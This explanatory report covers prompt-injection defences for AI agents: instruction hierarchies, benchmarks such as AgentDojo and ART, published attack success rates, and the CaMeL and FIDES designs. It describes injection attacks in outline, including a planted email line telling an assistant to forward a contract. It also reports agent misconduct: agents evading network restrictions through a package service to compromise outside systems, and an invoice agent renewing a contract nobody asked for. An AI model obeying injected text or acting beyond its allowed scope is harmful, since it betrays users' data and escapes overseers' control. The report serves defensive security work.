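# What deployed AI agents guarantee about security: the state of 2025 and the changes since

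## What it means to secure an agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps for a user. Besides returning text, as a chatbot does, it can search a mailbox, edit files, run programs, fill in web forms or pay an invoice. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that write software, Microsoft 365 Copilot handles an organisation's mail and documents, and several web browsers now come with an agent that clicks through pages for the user.

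Securing an agent means limiting the harm it can do when the model errs or when someone other than the user steers it. The second risk is the newer concern. An agent usually acts with its user's logins and access rights, and much of what it reads comes from strangers, including emails, web pages, shared documents and comments on code. Anyone who can put text in front of the model has some chance of influencing what the agent does with those rights.

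### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox. One message, from someone she has never met, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward a contract to a stranger. Whether the assistant sends the contract depends on mechanisms that are simpler than most people expect.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for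 one request, until the model produces a final answer.

In the inbox case, the model first calls a tool to fetch the unread messages. The harness fetches them and adds their text, including the stranger's line, to the prompt. On its next pass, the model processes the user's request and the stranger's line as parts of one sequence. If it then calls the forwarding tool, the harness receives a well-formed request that looks exactly like one the user might have wanted.

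A model can act only through tool calls, so the tool call is the natural place to check what an agent does. An attacker reaches the model through tool results.

### Why instructions and data mix

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads content containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

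Language models do not separate instructions from data. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers try to impose the distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a process that doesn't contain it. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party may always be able to talk into using its privileges.

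Developers label the parts of a prompt with markers called roles, which separate the system's text from the user's and from tool output, and they train models to give some roles more weight than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They trained classifiers to identify a passage's role from that activity, using identical passages under different labels so that only the label could make a difference. When they tested text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

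Agents need to follow some of the instructions they find in outside content, so the model can't simply be trained to ignore them all. A tool's documentation, for example, is supposed to change what the agent does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is asked to summarise one issue in a software project, discovers that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. The same mechanism produces this helpful addition and the forwarded contract. According to the paper, the two cases differ in where the new text came from and how far it changes the task, but the model has no dependable record of the text's origin.

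Prompt injection attempts also occur outside the laboratory, though the best-known cases still come from researchers. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's 2026 article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study of public web pages that found malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Scope, permission and trust

Three words that people often use interchangeably come apart in the inbox example.

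Scope is the set of actions and data the task calls for, which here means reading the messages and writing a summary. Permission is what the agent is technically able or allowed to do. When the user connected her mailbox, she probably clicked through a screen that let the assistant read everything, send mail and delete it. The assistant therefore has permission to forward the contract, even though doing so is far outside the scope.

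That gap causes trouble even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody gave the agent the job of signing a new contract. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish information from authority. A directory can supply a colleague's address, but it cannot authorise sending that colleague a document. By the same reasoning, the stranger's email may properly affect the summary but has no authority to give the agent instructions.

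Trust is what the user relies on to keep the agent within its scope. If the contract stays private only because the model reports the odd line in the email instead of obeying it and forwarding the contract to the stranger, the user depends on soft trust, which is protection that holds only if a model, a filter or a person judges correctly at the time. If the assistant's credential allows only reading, the mail server refuses the forward, however persuasive the email. This is hard enforcement, a limit that ordinary code, the operating system or a remote service applies whatever the model decides.

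A read-only credential is an instance of least privilege, the old security principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. This principle is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once, but an agent receives each task as a sentence, and the next sentence may need different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on a single issue in a software project, where the right permission covers that issue's page and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. That permission has to be derived from the request. If a model derives it, possibly with untrusted text already in its prompt, the system again depends on soft trust, only one step earlier.

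### Where a control can sit

Seven places are available, and the inbox example has a plausible control for each.

| Place | Control in the inbox example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer trains the model to disregard commands found in email | Soft trust |
| Written instructions | The prompt says never to forward mail unless the user asks | Soft trust |
| A filter or reviewer | A classifier scans incoming mail, or a second model judges each proposed action | Soft trust |
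| The harness's rules | Code rejects every call to the forwarding tool | Hard enforcement, for the calls the rule matches |
| The operating system | A sandbox keeps the agent's processes out of the folder that holds the contract | Hard enforcement |
| The network | A proxy blocks connections to all but listed addresses | Hard enforcement |
| The receiving service | The mail server accepts only read requests from this credential | Hard enforcement |

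People most often miss the distinction between the second and fourth rows. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model attempts. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls confusion between these layers the most common cause of lost control, though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured result.

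Hard enforcement can still cover less than the rule's author intended. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) matches the text of the command, so the same program invoked in another form may still run, even though the code enforces the rule exactly as written. For limits that don't depend on wording, the documentation refers readers to the sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

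Approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs, fall into both categories in the table. The harness can guarantee that the action won't run until the user answers, but not that she reads the question. Similarly, when an automatic reviewer (a second model) answers in her place, code reliably enforces the verdict, but the verdict isn't guaranteed to be correct.

A soft guarantee from a judge that is usually right works well against random errors, but it only delays an attacker who can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

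The soft layers are still useful, and moving every control to the bottom of the table wouldn't work. A network proxy can detect a connection to the mail provider, but the assistant needs that connection for legitimate work. Neither the proxy nor the operating system can distinguish a reply to a colleague from a contract being sent to a stranger. A reviewing model can at least compare the action with the request, but it relies on interpreting text, which an attacker can supply. The receiving service is often the best compromise, because it can check recipients and documents without interpreting the conversation. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and never relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must not happen automatically. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers,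 recommends adding classifiers to fixed controls because fixed controls alone may limit an agent's usefulness too much.

A hard limit also needs complete mediation, the principle that every request for a protected resource must pass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. The restrictions covered direct connections but not a shared service for fetching software packages, which would make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The agents went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outside attacker directing them.

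### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Strictly, a guarantee is a stated property that holds against a named adversary under named assumptions. To evaluate a claim that an agent is "secure" or "protected", a reader therefore needs to know which property is claimed, against which adversary, under what assumptions, and what the claim leaves out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines agent security in full. A secure system prevents prohibited actions and data flows, whatever the reason the model proposed them. The attacker controls web pages, documents or tool outputs, and needs no access to the model's internals. The guarantee assumes that the enforcement components outside the model can be trusted: the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, and the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action. The model itself is not trusted. The guarantee does not cover whether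 the policy captures what the user meant, which the paper treats as an unsolved problem.

Try the questions on a vendor who says that the inbox assistant cannot email anyone outside the company.

- **Property:** no message that the assistant sends reaches an outside address.
- **Adversary:** anyone who can email the user, and also the model itself when it goes wrong. An intruder who already runs the mail server is a different matter.
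- **Assumptions:** the server checks every recipient, including hidden copies, and the assistant cannot change the list of approved addresses.
- **Left out:** the contract can still go to the wrong colleague. It can also leave by a route other than email, since Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that loading an image or offering the user a link can carry data to an outsider.

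That guarantee is modest but real. By contrast, "our model blocks 99% of prompt injections" describes how a model did on some set of attacks. The claim may be true and useful, but it doesn't identify any action that the agent cannot take. Sandboxes need the same scrutiny because, as McKerchar observes, they don't protect against misuse of the credentials and tools that the agent legitimately holds.

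### Rules for combining permissions

Since nobody can promise that a model will resist injection, one response is to take away some of what a hijacked agent could do. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known version in June 2025. His "lethal trifecta" is a single agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three breaks the route for stealing data. The inbox assistant gets all three from a single connection, because a mailbox holds private letters, accepts text from anybody and sends mail. More often, the three come from separate parts that each look harmless. Willison was particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, because it encourages users to mix tools that no single vendor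 has reviewed together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The wording is broader than Willison's. "Change state" includes deleting records and making payments, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without human approval or another reliable check.

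Meta applies the rule to an email assistant like the one above. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. They can remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, they can let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two with a recipient list enforced in code or with a person who checks drafts. Code enforces the list strictly, while the second option relies on trusting the person, and a buyer can't tell from a claim of compliance alone which one she is getting. Meta concedes that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and says that the rule supplements least privilege without replacing it. An assistant that reads only trusted mail can still delete the archive by mistake, and trusted senders also forward things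 that strangers wrote.

The rule is also weak across sessions. It counts properties within one session and lets the developer start afresh with an empty prompt, but many agents now keep a memory between sessions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can persist in that memory and reappear in later work. An agent might read a hostile web page on Monday with no access to private data, then open the mailbox on Tuesday with Monday's note still in its memory, and each session would satisfy the rule. The rule covers this case only if the memory also counts as untrustworthy input.

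Even so, this is a better kind of rule than "use a robust model", because a developer can check most of it by reading a configuration. But it makes agents less useful. People want an inbox assistant to read mail from strangers, have access to the rest of the mailbox and send replies, and Meta accepts that some sought-after uses, such as background processes where stopping for approval is impractical, will not fit the rule cleanly. Information-flow control is meant to preserve more of that usefulness by labelling each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checking the labels before anything is sent.

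## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

The harness checks these labels outside the model, usually after the model has read the external text. Developers would much rather the model ignored injected instructions in the first place, so they train it to rank instructions by source and to withstand simulated attacks. They also mark external text so that it stands out, and run separate classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs.

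The resistance of models and filters is soft trust, which can be strong or weak. Researchers measured high attack success rates in 2025. The best rates from late 2026 are far lower, but each depends on how many attempts the attacker had.

### Training the model

An instruction hierarchy is an order of priority among the sources of text in a prompt. The developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a web page, an email or a tool result. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to follow this order. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked instruction was either compatible with the higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. They trained the model to follow compatible instructions and to answer as though it had never seen the conflicting ones. The trained model was also better at resisting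 kinds of attack that the examples had left out.

For the inbox assistant, the stranger's line about the contract should therefore carry no more authority than the rest of the email. But a ranking doesn't help much if the model assigns text the wrong rank, and Ye and colleagues found that models often do this with text that sounds like a user wrote it.

That may be part of why attacks through outside content remain harder to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on internal tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 99.79% on tests where the attack arrives in third-party content. Failures were about twenty times as common in the second set, but this ratio is rough because the attacks differed.

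Adversarial training fine-tunes a model on example attacks so that it learns to resist them. Google DeepMind (2025) built a large set of realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker planted injections aimed at sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the injections and continue with the user's request. The company reported a significantly lower attack success rate and no significant loss on normal tasks. OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way, against an automated red-teaming agent it calls GPT-Red.

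A model trained against an automated attacker may learn to resist that attacker's methods and little else. OpenAI checked for this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get harmful help. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed test set, and Astra still refused at high rates. This is decent evidence of generalisation, though a human attacker with a new idea may differ from both automated attackers more than they differ from each other.

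### Marking and screening outside text

A harness can also change outside text before the model sees it, so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft called this "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Their simplest version puts delimiters around the untrusted passage. Stronger versions insert a special character throughout the passage or encode it, and the prompt tells the model that anything in that form is only data. In their experiments, the attack success rate fell from above 50% to below 2%.

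The marking itself is ordinary code and always happens, but the model may still follow the marked text.

Classifiers are separate models that look for signs of an attack. Developers train them on known injections and, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, apply them to the main model's input, output and internal activity. In the inbox example, an input classifier might remove the stranger's email before the assistant reads it, and an output classifier might catch the contract before the assistant sends it. Automatic reviewers are similar, but they decide whether a proposed action may run.

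False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails. It will flag about 100 legitimate emails for every malicious one, and users will soon want it made less strict, which lets more attacks through. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends restricting tools and actions with limits that nothing in the prompt can override.

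### How AgentDojo builds a test

To judge whether a defence works, researchers must first define a successful attack. Much of the research has used the definition in AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an agent working with tools in four settings: an office suite, a team chat, a bank and a travel service.

Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants money sent to a different account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text in data the agent will read during the task. When the agent stops, short programs check the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the transfer. No second model judges the result, so an attacker can't win by fooling the judge.

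Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The banking setting, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. The four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 cases.

AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes the user's task when nobody attacks, how often it does so properly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. All three scores are necessary because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task. In the original 2024 tests, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

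Those figures are now out of date. The more lasting problem is that they came from attacks written in advance. Researchers can add new attacks to AgentDojo, but a good score on the stock attacks shows only that a defence stops those attacks. It is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has studied it.

### What a crowd of attackers found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition held in spring 2025. Participants tried to make 22 agents break their deployment policies across 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or carrying out forbidden financial actions. They could attack through the chat as well as through content the agent read, so the results cover more than prompt injection in the strict sense.

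The participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (a little over 3%) worked. The organisers then collected strong attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it against 19 models. Nearly all of the agents broke policy in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Robustness correlated only weakly with a model's size or general ability, so there was no reason then to expect the next, more capable model to fix the problem by itself. The 3% figure pools clumsy attempts with expert ones, so an attacker who has the best of the 60,000 is much better equipped than the average participant was.

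Gray Swan AI, the company behind the competition, has continued the format. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a later public contest devoted to indirect injection, in which the hostile text is placed in emails, documents or code repositories. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI were among the co-authors.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

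In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompting, extra training and filter models. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The difference was that Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and kept revising them according to the results, using several automated search methods and human competitors. A typical defence paper uses existing attacks, all devised before the defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Spotlighting, which had an earlier attack success rate below 2%, was among the defences they broke.

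That 90% probably overstates the chance that an email hijacks a product today. The researchers could try repeatedly and watch the results, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what it did. The researchers also mostly tested defences one at a time, while a 2026 product usually stacks several on top of a better-trained model. Still, the study gives strong reason to doubt any near-zero attack success rate until someone has tried to beat that particular defence.

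Google had reached a similar view of its own testing in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, which explains that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Google therefore uses automated optimisation to build the strongest attacks it can. The attacker in its test does not know the user's conversation, however, so a single injection has to extract sensitive information across many different conversations. This is more realistic than requiring success against one known prompt.

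### The rates in 2026

Developers publish these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.2 against known injection attacks, an approach that *The Attacker Moves Second* had just discredited. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models were scoring near the maximum on them.

Anthropic's system cards show most clearly how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Because results differ so much between environments,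 no single figure describes the model's robustness.

Later models did much better. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the ART benchmark on that model in 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6, and the rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the June card for Claude Fable 5 as showing that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

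OpenAI's most useful figure for Astra also comes from an outside tester. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks, selected from its 2026 competitions, against a version of the model with safeguards on. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and the harms included data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

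| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART, 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
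| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The last two rows can be compared fairly because they use the same attacks and the same number of attempts. Few other figures in the table can. The gap between 0.41% and 8.5% doesn't show that Claude is safer than Astra, since the attacks, the surfaces and possibly the unit of counting differ. Both companies have since documented newer models. In November, Anthropic published a card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

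Google's progress is harder to quantify. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026, it found no published injection test for Gemini 3. Future AGI, which sells software for guarding AI applications, has since described an improved result for Google's Argon model on Gray Swan's test, but still advises treating retrieved text as untrusted on every model. In November the security company PromptArmor claimed that its *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resists the attacks in the other known benchmarks, but good results on those benchmarks don't show that it will resist attacks during longer tasks.

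### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at the 299th. Cutting p to 0.1% is a real improvement because it moves the 50% point to 693 attempts, but sending 693 emails costs very little.

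Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off, as it is for Opus 4.6. If each attempt through the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In the actual test, reaching 78.6% took 200 attempts. The likely explanation is that 17.8% is an average over very different scenarios, some where attacks succeed almost at once and others where they fail however often the attacker tries.

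Suppose, as an extreme example, that attacks across 100 scenarios have an average success rate of 1%. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each scenario will break about 63 of them. If attacks instead always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, she will break only that one, however many attempts she makes, but anyone using the agent there has no protection.

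Other dependencies favour the attacker. Attackers learn from failed attempts, copy what worked elsewhere and choose the weakest target, and the formula allows for none of this. If a company gives the same assistant to 10,000 employees and someone sends them all the same email, the 10,000 attempts aren't independent, because the assistants run the same model on nearly the same text. An email that works once may well work for many of them.

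The unit of counting also matters, because Fable 5's rate of 0.41% could refer to individual attempts or to scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of breaking a scenario. If attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts each, the model is far more resistant.

### What a low rate is worth

A low attack success rate on a demanding test means that most casual attacks fail and that a serious attacker has to spend more time or find a new attack. When two models face the same attacks with the same number of attempts, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did, a buyer has good reason to prefer the one with the lower rate.

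A defence that blocks every attack in a test can still fail against later ones. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had also reported near-zero rates, until a new kind of attacker raised them.

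Injection rates also exclude failures that occur without an injection. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks that it deliberately made difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Even with a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, 3.0% of runs ended in some misaligned outcome. The rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. These are not everyday error rates, given the difficulty of the tasks, but better resistance to injection would not lower them.

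Finally, the rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on a tightly sandboxed agent could leak data or change systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. An 8.5% chance of a breach within 15 attempts might be acceptable for an assistant that can only draft replies for its user to check, but it would be reckless to accept that risk for one that can send payments on its own.

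## CaMeL and FIDES: rules enforced outside the model

Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from an untrusted source, and build the surrounding software to limit the harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) aims to make it impossible for untrusted input, once a model has taken it in, to trigger an action that harms the system or its environment. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet that standard reliably, so each of its patterns limits what an agent can do.

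How much an agent must give up depends on the design. In both CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, ordinary code makes the final decision about each action. Both build on a 2023 proposal to use two models instead of one.

### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but is never given text from outside. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. Code between them stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, so the privileged model can refer to an answer without receiving its contents.

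In the inbox example, the privileged model requests the unread messages and then a summary of them. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the stranger's line about the contract, and writes the summary. The code stores the summary under a name such as `$summary`, and the privileged model instructs the code to display `$summary`. The stranger can influence only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything.

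This works less well when the plan depends on a detail from the outside text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Anyone who can edit the notes may be able to make it return a different address. Because the privileged model never sees the address, the document would then go to the attacker even though every step ran as planned.

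Willison's pattern protects the control flow (which tools run, and in what order) but leaves the data flow (which values the tools receive) open to manipulation. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, identified this gap. Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the flaw was new to him.

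### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison's article and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describe the same sequence:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not yet seen any emails, files or web pages.
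2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. Where a step involves understanding text, the program calls the quarantined model and can require an answer of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name. A value computed from untrusted data counts as untrusted too.
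5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that checks the tags. Depending on the result, the call goes ahead, stops or waits for the user's approval.

For the inbox request, the program might be:

```
messages = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The privileged model finishes writing the program before the program's first line reads the stranger's text. The program contains no forwarding call, and nothing in an email can add one, so CaMeL doesn't need a policy to keep the contract private here.

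Policies matter once the task itself involves sending something. Say the user wants the contract to go to whoever asked for it this morning:

```
message = find_email("request for the contract")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Who wants it?", message)
contract = get_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

If the search returns the stranger's message, `address` will hold the stranger's address. The interpreter has recorded that this value came from an outsider's email, and that only the user and her lawyer may read the contract. A sensible policy lets `send_email` run if the recipient is a known contact or one of the document's permitted readers. The stranger is neither, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user, whether or not a model notices that the email looks odd.

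The interpreter can keep such records only if it can follow the program, so CaMeL restricts the Python it accepts. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's version has no user-defined or recursive functions. The paper's alternative, TACIT, has the agent write Scala code and checks that code before it runs, so that a function handling classified data cannot print the data or send it over the network. *CaMeLoT* addresses a different limitation. CaMeL applies its policies to each call as it happens, and those policies cannot express requirements over time, such as a review that must come before a payment.

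A more serious restriction is that the planner can't revise its plan after seeing what a tool returned. CaMeL suits a request like "Summarise my inbox" but not "Work through the to-do list in this morning's email", because the planner would have to read the list before it could write the program.

### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model decides its next step after each tool result. FIDES adds information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, and checks the data's labels before any tool runs.

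Each label has two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part. Writing ⊔ for "combined with":

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not reply to Marco on its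 own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could have sent the reply.

A proposed tool call has a label for the context in which the model chose it, and one for each argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the sequel from largely the same Microsoft team, write the general condition compactly. A call to tool f with context label ℓ and argument labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ may run if and only if

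ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here π_f and πᵢ are the limits that the policy sets for the tool and its arguments, and ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". For a tool that sends data d to recipients R, their policies amount to this:

allow send(R, d) if the decision and the arguments that must be trusted are all labelled T, or if R ⊆ readers(d)

The first alternative lets the user share the contract with somebody new if the instruction came from her and not from an email. The second lets an agent that has read untrusted text keep sending messages, as long as it tells people only what they were already entitled to read. The stranger might get the assistant to send him back his own message, but not the contract. Only the first alternative applies to actions such as deleting files, where nobody receives data.

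### Keeping the context trusted

Applied naively, these rules would make an agent almost useless. Once it read one email from a stranger, its whole context would become untrusted, and for the rest of the session it couldn't take consequential actions without approval.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns something more restricted than the current context, the harness stores it in a variable, shows the model only the variable's name and leaves everything else visible. In the inbox, the planner might see the dates of the messages but not their text. The planner can then pass the hidden text to a quarantined model, receive the summary as another variable and show that to the user, while the context stays trusted.

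The planner can also open the variable and read the messages itself, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The context then becomes untrusted, and the stranger's message may well lead the model to try to forward the contract. The harness refuses the call because the decision came from an untrusted context and the stranger isn't a permitted reader.

Costa and colleagues allow a middle option, in which the planner asks the quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether any message requests a meeting, and requires a yes or no. An attacker can falsify that answer but can't fit new instructions into it, so a policy may reasonably let the planner act on it. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept one untrusted bit while refusing an untrusted paragraph. This deliberately relaxes the restrictions on untrusted data. If the planner then creates a calendar event from details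 in the email, the attacker may have invented the meeting but still can't turn it into a payment.

### Prudentia: a planner that knows the rules

FIDES's planner isn't told which policies apply, so it may open a hidden email unnecessarily and then be unable to send anything. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to prevent this. Prudentia's model can see the labels and each tool's policy. Before it opens untrusted data, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

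It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can read the email and endorse it once instead of approving ten separate calls. But if she overlooks one hostile line in the email, the agent may treat that line as trusted too, and no later approval will catch it.

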